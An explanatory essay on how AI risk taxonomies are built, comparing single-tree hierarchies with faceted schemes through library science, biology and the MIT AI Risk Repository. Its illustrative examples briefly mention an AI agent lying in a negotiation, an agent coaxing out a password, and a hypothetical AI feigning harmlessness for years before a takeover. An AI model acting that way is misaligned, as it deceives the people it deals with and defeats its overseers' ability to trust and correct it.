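# Faceted and hierarchical taxonomies of AI risk, and why merging them fails

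## What a classification of AI risks is made of

A taxonomy of AI risks is a set of named categories for sorting the harms that AI causes or might cause. A company can use one as a checklist before it releases a product, an auditor can plan tests around it, and a regulator can use it to specify what counts as "harm" under a law. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with the development or deployment of AI. This definition covers both plagiarism and pandemics, so some sorting is hard to avoid.

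Two designs are common for classifying AI risks. In a tree, each risk has exactly one place, much as a species has one place in the animal kingdom. In a faceted scheme, each risk gets a value on several separate properties, such as who caused it and when. Librarians and biologists have used these designs far longer than AI researchers have. Dozens of AI risk taxonomies now exist, and several teams have tried to combine them. The AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues, is a public database built from 74 earlier frameworks, with two classifications of its own. AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, is a single tree that draws on government regulations and company policies. How well taxonomies can be combined depends on what they consist of.

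### False news before an election

Suppose a client pays an operator to sway an election. In the weeks before the vote, the operator uses a language model (a program that generates text) to write false news articles and posts them on websites that look like local newspapers.

Suppose an operator uses a model already on the market to deceive voters. Someone who sorts risks by harm will file this under misinformation, because voters end up believing false things. Someone who sorts by intent will file it under malicious use, because the operator meant to deceive. Someone who sorts by cause will attribute it to a human, because a person decided to do it and the model followed instructions. Someone who sorts by timing will place it after deployment, because the model had already been released. All four classifications are correct because they answer different questions about the same event. Choosing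 between them is necessary only if the event must go in a single category.

This operator is fictional, but there are similar real cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 701* concerns a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Russia who reportedly used ChatGPT and other AI tools to set up more than 160 fake news sites. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had shut down an Iranian operation with seven fake journalist personas and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

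The Florida case also shows that two careful catalogues can describe the same incident with almost no labels in common and still not contradict each other. The AI Incident Database applies Slattery and colleagues' two classifications to it. On their Causal Taxonomy, which covers how a risk comes about, the incident is human, intentional and post-deployment. On their Domain Taxonomy, which covers the kind of hazard or harm, it belongs to "Malicious actors & misuse". A program assigned these labels, so they carry less weight than an editor's judgment would, though here they look right. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its own incident monitor, and the OECD's *AI-Driven Pro-Russian Disinformation Targets US Elections* (2024) describes the same network. It lists the harm types as public interest, reputational, psychological, and human or fundamental rights,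 the affected parties as the general public and government, and the AI's task as content generation.

### Items, categories and axes

A taxonomy sorts items. In the AI Incident Database, each item is an actual incident. In other schemes, an item may be a type of harm or a clause of a policy. The items in the AI Risk Repository are 1,725 risk descriptions that Slattery and colleagues took from other people's taxonomies. Some descriptions fall inside others. For example, "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" is part of the broader entry "Privacy risks". The number of separate dangers is therefore probably much smaller than 1,725.

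An item also needs enough detail for someone to classify it. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without guessing at the intended meaning, and 136 descriptions had too little detail for the Causal Taxonomy. "AI could damage political institutions" would be hard to place, while the election case is easy because it specifies who did what, and when.

A category, or class, is a named group to which people assign items. Its definition determines which items belong in it, and its name is only a label. The Domain Taxonomy places deliberate campaigns like the operator's under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", although the name of another subdomain, "False or misleading information", also seems to fit the operator's articles. That subdomain is in a different domain, and its definition covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently. Slattery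 and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation is relevant to both domains, and their coders had to pick the more relevant one.

To split a category, the designer needs a principle of division, the one property that decides which subcategory an item goes into. False information might be split by intent, into lies and honest errors, or by medium, into text, images and sound. The risk assessment framework *Astra* (2026) has examples of both lies and honest errors: disinformation from a state, and a healthcare chatbot that gives out misinformation because its data are poor. The two may mislead people equally and differ only in intent.

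An axis, or facet, is a property with its own list of values. The classifier places every item on each axis separately, whereas a principle of division may apply to only one category. Intent, for example, might divide only the category of false information, but if it is an axis, the classifier also records it for the biased hiring tool and the leaking chatbot.

The Causal Taxonomy has three axes. Entity can be human, AI or other; intent can be intentional, unintentional or other; timing can be pre-deployment, post-deployment or other. Each risk gets exactly one value on each axis, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and the election case is one of them. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, uses the same three axes but drops "other", which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations and no value for unclear cases. In the AI Risk Repository, about a fifth of the coded risks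 are "other" on the entity axis, either because the source was vague or because the harm arose from a person and a system together. The extra value seems necessary for abstract risk descriptions, though news reports of actual incidents may be specific enough to do without it.

Granularity is how fine or coarse the categories are. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, whereas AIR 2024 has 314 risk types. Axes also vary in granularity. The Causal Taxonomy has one value for everything after deployment, but *Astra* separates the rollout of a system from its later use, and puts malicious disinformation under use. To compare records, someone can change "usage" in an *Astra* record to "post-deployment" without looking at the case again. Converting "post-deployment" to an *Astra* value means going back to the case to see whether the trouble began at rollout or afterwards.

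Finally, every classification has an intended user, whether or not its designers name one. The textbook chapter *Understanding Classification* notes that a classification of diseases helps physicians with diagnosis and also helps with accounting and billing. The users of AI schemes can differ even more. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* offers three ways to view its incidents, including the MIT taxonomy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, contributed a taxonomy of harms for people who work on public policy, with a field for the sector in which the system was deployed. The third, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers what an engineer would want to know, namely the technology and the technical failure behind an incident. An analyst could record plenty about the election case in the CSET taxonomy, but might leave GMF's field for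 technical failure nearly empty, since the model arguably did just what its user asked.

### Trees and facets, merges and mappings

A hierarchy, or single tree, is a classification in which each class has exactly one parent and each item has exactly one place. To file the election case, you start at the top and take one branch at each fork, perhaps from malicious use to influence operations to false news. This tree splits risks by intent first, so false news that a model produces by accident falls under a different top-level branch.

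A faceted scheme describes an item by combining values from several axes. It labels the election case as misinformation, intentional, human and post-deployment, and a user can search on one or more of these values. The idea comes from library science. The International Society for Knowledge Organization's encyclopedia article *facet analysis* quotes the British librarian B. C. Vickery, who described the method as sorting a field's terms into "homogeneous, mutually exclusive facets", each derived from a single characteristic.

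Merging taxonomies means replacing two or more of them with a single set of categories. People who used the old taxonomies then classify their items under the new set, and their new records omit any distinction that the set lacks.

A mapping, or crosswalk, leaves the taxonomies unchanged and lists how their categories relate. For example, it might list category A in one scheme as equivalent to category B in another, or as narrower than it. Users of each scheme can keep their vocabulary, but someone has to update the list when either scheme changes.

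### Why people want one shared taxonomy

The number of schemes is part of the reason. The first version of the AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks. By December 2025 the count had reached 74, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Some of the added frameworks predate the first version, such as a 2023 UK government paper in the last batch. But the field is young, since Slattery and colleagues report that all but five of the 74 documents appeared after 2020. More than 74 taxonomies exist, because the team left out anything not in English and frameworks for a single sector or kind of risk.

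These frameworks overlap only partly. On average, they cover eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. The team defined these subdomains itself, and a different list would give different figures. A company that relies on one framework may therefore have large gaps in its checklist and no way to see them. The frameworks also differ in the technology they cover. Thirteen deal with large language models and ten with generative AI, while 27 never define which kind of AI they mean.

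This most affects people who have to compare results. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that regulators cannot readily compare audits from different providers, and that clients cannot tell how much an audit covers. They work for an auditing company that promotes its own taxonomy, so they have an interest in the matter, but the complaint is plausible. Governments have expressed a similar wish through the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, whose roadmap on trustworthy AI called shared terminologies and taxonomies essential.

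Slattery and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, the jingle-jangle fallacies, to describe a problem with the words used to classify AI risks. People commit the jingle fallacy when they take different things to be the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when they take one thing to be several because it has several names.

Their example of a jingle is "privacy". One framework uses the word for a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and another uses it for freedom from government surveillance. An engineer can reduce leaks by removing personal details from the data before training. Surveillance can arise from a system that leaks nothing and works exactly as the state intended, and a law is more likely than a filter to remedy it. Two companies that both report having dealt with privacy may therefore have dealt with different risks. The Domain Taxonomy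 separates the two by putting leaks under "Privacy & security" and malicious surveillance in the same subdomain as disinformation.

Jangles are just as easy to find. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the name "PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information) for a risk that IBM's AI Risk Atlas lists as "revealing personal information in output", and they treat the two as an exact match. The same label can also have different meanings within a single project. Subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in Slattery and colleagues' paper, but fraud and scams on the project's website, in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Repository). Anyone who joined spreadsheets from the two sources on that number would match different risks.

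Both fallacies cause errors when a team merges schemes by matching category names. The team will put the two kinds of privacy, which are unrelated problems, into one category, and will count the leak of personal data twice because it has two names. To avoid these errors, the team has to read the definitions, but it will then find that the schemes divide risks by different properties. The table gives five examples. Its details on the schemes other than MIT's come from a survey by Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*.

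| Scheme | What it sorts | What it divides on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk descriptions | Entity, intent and timing; separately, domain of hazard or harm |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Risks | Where the risk originates: training data, inference, output, non-technical, agentic |
| OECD framework | Uses of AI systems | People and planet; economic context; data and input; AI model; task and output |
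| CSET AI Harm Framework | Harms | Tangible or intangible; actual or potential |
| GMF | Incidents | The system's goals, its technologies, the technical causes of the incident |

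## Single-tree hierarchies and the order of division

IBM's atlas first splits risks by where they originate, while CSET's framework separates tangible from intangible harms. Anyone who builds a tree has to make such a choice at every fork. The oldest method for making these choices is logical division.

### Logical division

Plato used the method to define the sophist. He began with a general kind, split it in two, kept the half that contained sophists, and repeated this until only sophists were left. Frické sets out the modern version in *Logical division*. You start with one class that contains everything you want to sort, such as AI risks. You choose one principle of division, such as intent, and split the class into intentional and unintentional risks. You then choose a principle for each of these classes and split it again, stopping when finer classes would be of no use. The first class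 is the root of the tree, and the classes you never split are its leaves.

Each split adds a condition to the definition of the resulting class. If the parent is the class of all x for which P(x) holds, and property Q marks one of its children, that child is the class of all x for which both P(x) and Q(x) hold. A leaf three splits down therefore has three conditions in addition to being an AI risk.

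Frické takes the rules from a 1918 logic textbook by J. J. Toohey. Subclasses of the same parent must not overlap, and every item in the parent must belong to one of them. Each split must use only one principle. Toohey also asked for small steps, so a designer should not go straight from animals to horses if mammals come in between.

The main reason to divide by only one principle at a time is to prevent classes from overlapping. Frické gives the example of the London Education Classification, which divided learners into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives. The first three differ by age, but "parent" is a family relationship and "housewife" an occupation, so a mother of 40 who looks after the home fits three classes. Mixed principles need not cause trouble immediately. A scheme that divides men into Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists may work well enough until someone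 has to classify a French artist.

Coverage is harder to guarantee because nobody knows every kind of AI risk in advance. A designer can guarantee it by always splitting a class into things that have some property and things that lack it. The Victorian logician W. S. Jevons thought this absurd for ordinary use, since you would divide the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex, then divide not-Middlesex into Surrey and not-Surrey, and so on. Most designers instead list the kinds they know and add a class for everything else, as Slattery and colleagues did with "other".

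One advantage of a tree that follows these rules is inheritance, which means that whatever is true of a whole class is true of all its subclasses. For example, a company might decide that every malicious use of its model calls for account monitoring. It can write that rule once, and the rule will also apply to kinds of malicious use added to the tree later.

Every item also belongs to only one leaf, which makes counting easy. Suppose false news and fraud are the only two leaves under malicious use, and a regulator has 40 reports of the first and 25 of the second. The total for malicious use is 65. If a report could belong to both leaves, the number of separate reports could be anywhere from 40 to 65, and the regulator would have to check for duplicates to get the total.

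### Three axes, six trees

The rules require one principle at each split, but they don't settle which principle to use first. Take three axes with two values each: entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and harm (misinformation or privacy). This makes eight combinations. Any of the three axes can split the root, either of the remaining two can come next, and the last one goes at the bottom, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible trees. Here is the one that splits by entity, then intent, then harm, with an example at each leaf:

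```
AI risks
├─ Human
│  ├─ Intentional
│  │  ├─ Misinformation: false news before an election
│  │  └─ Privacy: a state reads its citizens' messages
│  └─ Unintentional
│     ├─ Misinformation: an editor prints AI text unchecked
│     └─ Privacy: a nurse pastes records into a chatbot
└─ AI
   ├─ Intentional
   │  ├─ Misinformation: an AI agent lies in a negotiation
   │  └─ Privacy: an AI agent coaxes out a password
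   └─ Unintentional
      ├─ Misinformation: a chatbot gives the wrong dose
      └─ Privacy: a model outputs a stranger's phone number
```

This tree suits someone who wants to know what people do with AI, because all four human cases are in one branch. A privacy officer would find it awkward, since the four privacy cases are in four different places. The officer might prefer to split by harm, then entity, then intent:

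```
AI risks
├─ Misinformation
│  ├─ Human
│  │  ├─ Intentional: false news before an election
│  │  └─ Unintentional: an editor prints AI text unchecked
│  └─ AI
│     ├─ Intentional: an AI agent lies in a negotiation
│     └─ Unintentional: a chatbot gives the wrong dose
└─ Privacy
   ├─ Human
   │  ├─ Intentional: a state reads its citizens' messages
   │  └─ Unintentional: a nurse pastes records into a chatbot
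   └─ AI
      ├─ Intentional: an AI agent coaxes out a password
      └─ Unintentional: a model outputs a stranger's phone number
```

Now the privacy cases are together and the human cases are split between two branches. Intent has moved from the second level to the third, so the intentional cases are in four places instead of two. Only a tree that divides by intent first would bring them together.

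A single tree repeats each value once for every combination of values on the axes above it. If the first axis has a values and the second has b, each value of the second appears in a places and each value of the third in a × b places. Merging Slattery and colleagues' two classifications into one tree, with entity, intent and timing above the seven domains, would put each domain in 27 places, one for each causal combination.

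In library science, the order in which a scheme combines its axes is called its citation order. Hjørland's *Citation order* quotes Vanda Broughton, who calls the properties that this order scatters "distributed relatives". Privacy is a distributed relative in the first tree, and human causation is one in the second.

The order of division matters when the designer uses different principles in different branches, which the rules of division allow. If every branch uses the same principles, all six trees have the same eight leaves, and the privacy officer can simply visit four of them. If the designer instead split human risks by harm and AI risks by technical fault, the officer could find the privacy cases that people cause, but would have no leaf to visit for those that AI causes.

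People also cut trees short. The Dewey Decimal Classification, the most widely used library scheme, has an abridged edition for small collections. Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz (2009) explain in *The Dewey Decimal Classification* that the editors make it by cutting off the lower levels of the full edition, which reduces the main list from nearly 27,000 numbers to nearly 5,000. Cutting the first tree above after two levels leaves categories such as "human, intentional" and no record of harm. Cutting the second at the same point leaves categories such as "misinformation, human" and no record of intent. Two organisations could start from the same axes and the same eight leaves, publish short versions, and end up with four categories each and none in common. Nobody could convert one set of records into the other without going back to the cases.

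Library scientists have tried to find a best order. *The classification (BC2)* describes how the second edition of the British Bliss scheme starts with whatever reflects the purpose of a subject. In medicine this is the type of person, followed by parts of the body, processes such as disease, and actions such as treatment. A book on nursing children with cancer therefore goes under paediatrics, then cancer, then nursing. Anyone who wants everything on nursing has to look under every kind of patient and disease. According to ISKO, Jack Mills, one of the scheme's designers, found so many ways to arrange a subject that he thought it rash to call one of them the best, and he asked only for an order with no clearly better alternative.

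### Dewey's shelves

Librarians could not avoid the problem, because a printed book can stand in only one place. Melvil Dewey's scheme, published in 1876, has ten main classes, such as religion, science and technology. Each class splits into ten divisions and each division into ten sections, with further decimals for finer subdivisions. By 1996 more than 200,000 libraries in 135 countries used it, according to figures quoted in Hjørland's *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*.

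The scheme began as an enumerative one. OCLC's *Dewey Decimal Classification glossary* defines an enumerative scheme as one whose designers combine complex subjects in advance and list them with their numbers, so a librarian looks up the right entry instead of building one. A book about unemployed carpenters has two characteristics, employment status and occupation, and the list may allow for only one. The editors then set a preference order so the librarian knows which characteristic to use. Without it, one library might file the book under unemployment and another under carpentry.

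Dewey divides first by academic discipline, so "it scatters subjects by discipline", as the introduction to the scheme puts it. A book about water may belong to religion, economics, chemistry or history, and a reader who wants everything on the subject has to look in several places. Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz give the example of garlic, which has five numbers: 584.33 as a plant in botany, 635.26 as a garden crop, 615.32433 in pharmacology, 641.3526 as food and 641.6526 in cooking.

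Dewey addressed this from the first edition with the Relative Index, an alphabetical list of subjects that gives all five numbers under "garlic". The index is in effect a second arrangement of the library, by subject instead of discipline. So even the most successful single tree has always depended on a second arrangement for readers who start from a different axis.

The Dewey Decimal tree is less tidy than it looks. Benjamin Custer, who edited the 1965 edition, admitted that earlier editions had not always kept different principles of division apart. Frické gives the example of a volume of Keats's complete poetry and selected prose, which has to go under 820, the general number for English literature, because it fits none of the subclasses. Dividing by ten also causes problems, because subjects do not naturally come in tens. Geometry is 516 and numerical analysis is 518, but 517 is unused.

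Since 1965 the Dewey Decimal Classification has borrowed from faceted classification, an approach associated with the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan, and librarians can now build many numbers from parts. The Internet is 004.678, geographic treatment adds 09, and Africa adds 6, so a book on the Internet in Africa gets 004.678096. The parts must still follow a fixed order because the number has to mark a position on a shelf.

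Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz explain that Dewey's rule of one number per document comes from its origin as a way to order physical materials, and that an electronic catalogue can give a document several numbers. An AI risk database has no physical materials to order, so the best remaining reason to give each risk a single place is that it makes totals simple. Simple totals are useful, but a database can also produce them by counting along one axis at a time.

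### Why biologists can defend one tree

Biologists have a much stronger argument for a single tree than librarians do, though it took them some time to find it. In the eighteenth century Carl Linnaeus arranged living things in nested ranks, from kingdoms down to species. He made some of his groups by logical division, such as feathered and not feathered. He grouped plants by the number of stamens and pistils, the male and female parts of the flower. John Stuart Mill, whom ISKO quotes, objected that this leads us to think together of plants that have little else in common.

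Division also failed because members of a species often share many traits without any one trait being common to all of them, so there was no reliable property to divide by. According to Frické, the attempt ended in about the middle of the nineteenth century, after which biologists turned to common ancestry.

Ancestry produces nested groups. The twentieth-century German entomologist Willi Hennig based a rule on this, that a group deserves a name only if it is monophyletic, meaning it consists of one ancestor and all of its descendants. If two such groups share a species, the founders of both are on that species' single line of ancestors. If the founders differ, one is an ancestor of the other, and everything that descends from the later founder also descends from the earlier one. The smaller group therefore lies wholly inside the larger. Any two monophyletic groups are thus either nested or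 completely separate, as a tree requires.

The argument assumes that every lineage comes from one parent lineage. Hybrids are exceptions, as are bacteria that pass genes to unrelated bacteria. Biologists have also argued about whether ancestry alone should decide the groups. But the assumption is nearly true for most animals, so the order of division can follow the order in which lineages split, whereas Dewey had to choose an order himself. A biologist who gets the order wrong can find this out from fossils or DNA.

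A tree of descent is also useful for making predictions. A tree that divided animals first by where they live would group whales with fish. But whales descend from land mammals, and from that alone you would expect a newly discovered whale species to breathe air and feed its young on milk. Mill wanted a scientific classification to produce groups about which people can say many important things beyond the property that defines them.

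Non-living things can also have lines of descent. Campbell and Mayhew, in *A Phylogenetic Approach to Bibliographic Families and Relationships*, apply biologists' methods to works in library catalogues. So it is at least reasonable to look for similar lines of descent in AI.

### Do AI risks have a natural order?

AI risks do not descend from common ancestors as species do, but a single tree does not require ancestry. Chemists classify the elements without it, and Frické counts this as a partial success for logical division. A natural order requires a deep property that explains many others. Among AI risks, the best candidate is the failure mechanism, the process inside or around a system that leads to the harm.

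*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) provides good examples for this view. A language model learns from a huge body of text which words are likely to follow which. If the text contains stereotypes, the model may repeat them. If it contains private details, the model may reveal them, and researchers have got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. If the text contains falsehoods, the model will assign a fairly high probability to similar falsehoods. In these cases, discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation all arise when a model reproduces its training text, even though the people they harm would see them as unrelated.

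A tree with this mechanism near the top would be useful in some of the ways a biologist's tree is. An engineer who learned of a new kind of sensitive text in the training data could expect the model to reproduce it, and could try a remedy that had worked elsewhere in the branch. Better selection of training text, for example, helps against several of these harms. The earlier *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models (2021)* discusses where risks originate as well as their types, so the idea is as old as the taxonomy.

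AI models can literally descend from one another. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further, and a flaw in the old model can reappear in the new one. But this produces a family tree of models rather than risks, and one model can have many risks. The tree is also not very clean, since developers train models on the output of other models too.

The examples that support the mechanism view also create problems for it. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model would still produce misinformation if its training text contained only true statements, because a likely sentence isn't necessarily correct, and "birds can fly" looks almost the same as "birds cannot fly". Privacy also has a second mechanism, since a model might infer someone's politics or sexual orientation from the way they write, even with no data about them. Mechanism would therefore be one more axis with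 distributed relatives, since a tree that split risks first by mechanism would put misinformation and privacy in at least two places each.

Harms are also hard to arrange in a single tree because a harm usually has several causes at once, whereas a species has one parent lineage. The false news before the election needed a model that writes fluently, a client willing to pay, an operator, and websites that readers took for local newspapers. If any of these had been missing, the harm would have been smaller or would not have occurred. None of them descends from the others, and no evidence like the fossil record could show which should come first. For economic harms, such as the loss of good jobs, Weidinger and colleagues say that the outcome depends on commercial and social factors that are hard to disentangle.

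On the evidence so far, the case against a natural order of division is stronger. Mechanisms may well support a good tree for a narrow set of technical failures, but not for everything that people call an AI risk. The categories are closer to what Frické calls artificial kinds, which people make for a purpose, like income bands for taxpayers. He thinks logical division works best for these because the designer is free to write definitions that obey its rules. A tree of AI risks can therefore follow those rules completely, but its designers still have to choose the order of division, and another team can choose a different order without being wrong.

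Mills (2004) argues in *Faceted Classification and Logical Division in Information Retrieval* that applying logical division thoroughly to the contents of a library naturally produces a faceted scheme. On this view, an enumerative tree's long list of ready-made classes is a sign that its designer stopped dividing too early.

### The six areas of Weidinger and colleagues

Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy influenced later schemes. The team, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, held workshops to think of possible harms and then searched the literature for gaps. They sorted the resulting 21 risks into six areas according to "common underlying themes". They therefore started with individual risks and grouped them, whereas logical division starts with one class and splits it. Their procedure did not require a single principle for the top-level division, and the six areas do not follow one.

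| Area | What mainly puts a risk there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Harm to social groups | Stereotypes about a religion |
| Information hazards | Harm from private or sensitive information | A leaked phone number |
| Misinformation harms | False or poor information, without malicious intent | Wrong advice on a medicine |
| Malicious uses | The user's intent | Disinformation, fraud |
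| Human-computer interaction harms | The setting: a conversation with a user | Undue trust in a human-like chatbot |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Harm to the environment or economy | Energy use |

Four of the areas depend mainly on harm, one on intent and one on setting. As with the French artist, the test is whether anything falls into two of them. A scammer's chatbot that gets bank details by talking to a victim is both a malicious use and a harm that arises in conversation. Weidinger and colleagues list such scams under malicious uses. Voice assistants that present themselves as female and submissive promote a stereotype, which seems to belong in the first area, but they appear in the fifth. The fifth area also has its own privacy risk, since people may tell a human-like chatbot things they would otherwise keep private.

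The choice of setting made more sense in 2022 than it does now. The paper deals with language models in general, and conversation is the only particular application it considers, so the fifth area held the extra risks of that use. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and conversation became the ordinary way to use a language model, so the fifth area now covers a large part of what people do with these systems.

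The split between misinformation and disinformation has lasted better. When a model produces a false article, the risk is in the third area if the user meant no harm and in the fourth if the user wanted to deceive people, even though the text may be identical. The split is useful in practice because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce honest errors by having the model look up and cite sources, but this would do little to stop the election operator. Weidinger and colleagues recommend limiting access and monitoring use in the operator's case.

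They also recognise the drawback that telling whether someone is using a model for disinformation or for entertainment may require knowing the user's intention, and finding that out may be impossible or may invade privacy. An evaluator who has only the text cannot say which area it belongs to. The tree also applies intent unevenly. It uses intent to separate two kinds of false information, but in the first area it does not separate a model that insults people unprompted from a user who sets out to produce racist abuse.

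Weidinger and colleagues do apply one property across the whole taxonomy, labelling every risk as either "observed" in language models or "anticipated". Fraud was still only anticipated in 2022. The label behaves like an axis because it can change as evidence appears without moving the risk in the tree. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, go further in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, a paper on how to test models. It sets out six ways of characterising harmful text, and so describes the same harm by several properties.

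Slattery and colleagues took the six areas as the starting point for their Domain Taxonomy because the paper and its companions were among the most cited in their review, the areas resembled those of many other taxonomies, and the team had updated the scheme over several publications. These are sensible reasons, but none concerns whether the areas overlap. The Domain Taxonomy still has a domain for malicious actors beside domains for kinds of harm, and it still separates false information from disinformation by intent. If another framework has a single category for false content, a coder fitting it into the Domain Taxonomy has to choose between the two, even if intent played no part in that framework.

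## Faceted schemes and how their axes are found

The coder's difficulty goes away if harm and intent are separate axes, because the coder can record "false content" as the harm and "other" as the intent without guessing what the framework's designers had in mind. But someone first has to work out which axes a subject has, and librarians have had a method for this since the 1920s and 1930s.

### Ranganathan's five categories

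S. R. Ranganathan published the first edition of his Colon Classification in 1933. In *Genesis of Colon Classification* he traces it to an evening in October 1924, when he and W. C. Berwick Sayers tried to design a library scheme in the cafeteria of University College London. They saw at once that time and place could be components of almost any subject. They also easily identified a component that changes with the subject, such as the crop in agriculture. Ranganathan later called this component "personality". They grouped a few others under the name "problem".

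Ranganathan eventually settled on five categories for all knowledge. Personality is the main thing a work is about, such as an organ of the body in medicine. Matter covers materials and properties, energy covers processes and activities, and space and time have their ordinary meanings. Librarians often abbreviate the five to PMEST.

To classify a book, a librarian breaks its subject into parts, decides which category each part belongs to, looks up the number for each part in a list, and joins the numbers in a fixed order. A punctuation mark in front of each number shows its category. For example, a work about research in India in 1950 on treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays gets the class number `L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5`.

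| Part of the number | Meaning | Category |
|---|---|---|
| L | Medicine | Main class |
| ,45 | Lungs | Personality |
| ;421 | Tuberculosis | Matter (a property of the lungs) |
| :6 | Treatment | Energy |
| ;253 | X-rays | Matter |
| :f | Research | Energy |
| .44 | India | Space |
| 'N5 | 1950 | Time |

Matter and energy appear twice because the work involves two things of each kind. Nobody had to foresee this subject and give it an entry, as the editors of an enumerative scheme would have. For the same research in another country, the librarian changes only the 44.

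Personality is the weak point of the five categories. Satija's *Fundamental categories* lists a "residual method" for identifying it, in which the librarian sets aside whatever belongs to the other four categories and calls the remainder personality. This works in medicine, where the remainder is usually an organ, but in other subjects it can be hard to say what the remaining items have in common.

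### Facets from the subject itself

The Classification Research Group, which British librarians formed in 1952, kept Ranganathan's method but dropped the idea that every subject must use the same five categories. Its members, who included Vickery and Mills, drew the facets for each subject from that subject's literature.

Douglas Foskett, another member, did this for the International Labour Organization library's documents on safety at work. After studying the literature, he chose facets for special classes of workers and industries, sources of hazards, accidents and diseases, preventive measures, and organisation and administration, plus one for general works. A report on guards that stop presses from crushing hands in car factories would take values from four of these: car factories, presses, hand injuries and guards. A librarian using the five universal categories would first have to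 decide whether the press, the injury or the worker was the personality.

The same procedure works for descriptions of AI risks, such as "a police force tracks protesters with face recognition", "a chatbot reveals a patient's record to a stranger" and "a hiring tool rejects older applicants". Their terms fall into three candidate axes: who or what acts (police force, chatbot, hiring tool), what happens (tracks, reveals, rejects) and who suffers (protesters, a patient, older applicants). The OECD's incident monitor records who suffers, while the two classifications in the AI Risk Repository have no axis for this.

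The designer then tries the draft on more descriptions. If a power cut disables the system that ranks patients in an emergency room, the cause is neither a person nor an AI, so the designer needs another value for what acts or a value for everything else. It also helps to check that values on one axis can combine with values on another. If a value for what acts already implies what happens, the designer has probably mixed two properties.

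### Adding labels and multiplying combinations

The designer of a faceted scheme has to define each value only once. If there are k axes with n₁, n₂, …, nₖ values, the designer writes n₁ + … + nₖ definitions, and coders can describe n₁ × … × nₖ combinations.

The Causal Taxonomy, for example, needs only 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 labels for its 27 combinations. Adding a fourth axis with 24 types of harm brings the totals to 33 labels and 27 × 24 = 648 combinations. A single tree that makes the same distinctions, with harm at the bottom, needs 687 categories: 3 at the first level, 9 at the second, 27 at the third and 648 at the fourth.

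The difference matters most when the subject changes. If someone identifies a twenty-fifth type of harm, the faceted scheme needs one new label, while the tree needs 27 new leaves. AI risks change quickly, so this is a fairly strong argument for facets.

But useless axes also multiply the number of combinations. An axis for the day of the week on which the harm occurred would multiply it by seven.

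### How the MIT team took "cause" apart

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system might become dangerous by two timings and four causes, which gives eight paths. The letters for the paths are Yampolskiy's, and each path has one of the paper's examples.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) Someone builds an AI weapon | (c) Designers give the system the wrong goals | (e) Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | (g) A self-improving AI starts to pursue its own goals |
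| After deployment | (b) A hacker makes a system meant to cure cancer maximise it | (d) A system hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" | (f) A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept a system friendly | (h) An AI pretends to be harmless for years while waiting to take over |

Slattery and colleagues started their Causal Taxonomy from this grid because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. They assign path b to a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, a case much like the election operator's.

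The four causes mix several properties. "On purpose" and "by mistake" differ in intent, "independently" means that the danger came from the AI itself, and "environment" means that nobody meant or did anything. This is the same problem as in the French artist example. The AI in path h that hides its plans acts both independently and on purpose. Yampolskiy puts it in the same cell as self-improving systems that simply make bad decisions, and the grid cannot separate them. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most of the problems he lists would fit more than one category.

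Before coding anything, Slattery and colleagues split cause into two axes. One, still called "cause", recorded whether the risk came from inside or outside the AI system, and the other recorded intent. A coder could now pair an internal cause with either a deliberate act or an accident. The split didn't solve everything immediately, because the team's conversion table matched "independently" with "unintentional", which would classify a scheming AI's behavior as an accident.

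Three members of the team then coded a sample of risks and found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. One coder might attribute a biased hiring tool to "careless developers" and another to "incomplete data". The coders had mostly been recording who or what acted, so the team replaced "cause" with "actor" and used AI and human as its main values.

They also moved "environment" from intent to actor. Coders had used it only for risks that had no actor, and all of those risks were also unintentional. While "environment" was a value of intent, a coder who chose it for the cosmic ray could not also record that nobody had intended the harm. After the move, the coder could record both.

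The draft had both "unclear" and "unintentional" as values of intent. Coders found that they could confuse the two, so the team changed "unclear" to "ambiguous".

After a second round of coding, the team cut every axis to three values. The first draft had four values for cause, five for intent and four for timing, which made 13 labels and 80 combinations. The final version has 9 labels and 27 combinations. This made coding quicker, but the team had to fold "environment" into the catch-all value "other", so readers can no longer search for physical faults such as the cosmic ray.

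Finally, four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" blurred the line between AI agents and AI tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team therefore changed the name to "entity".

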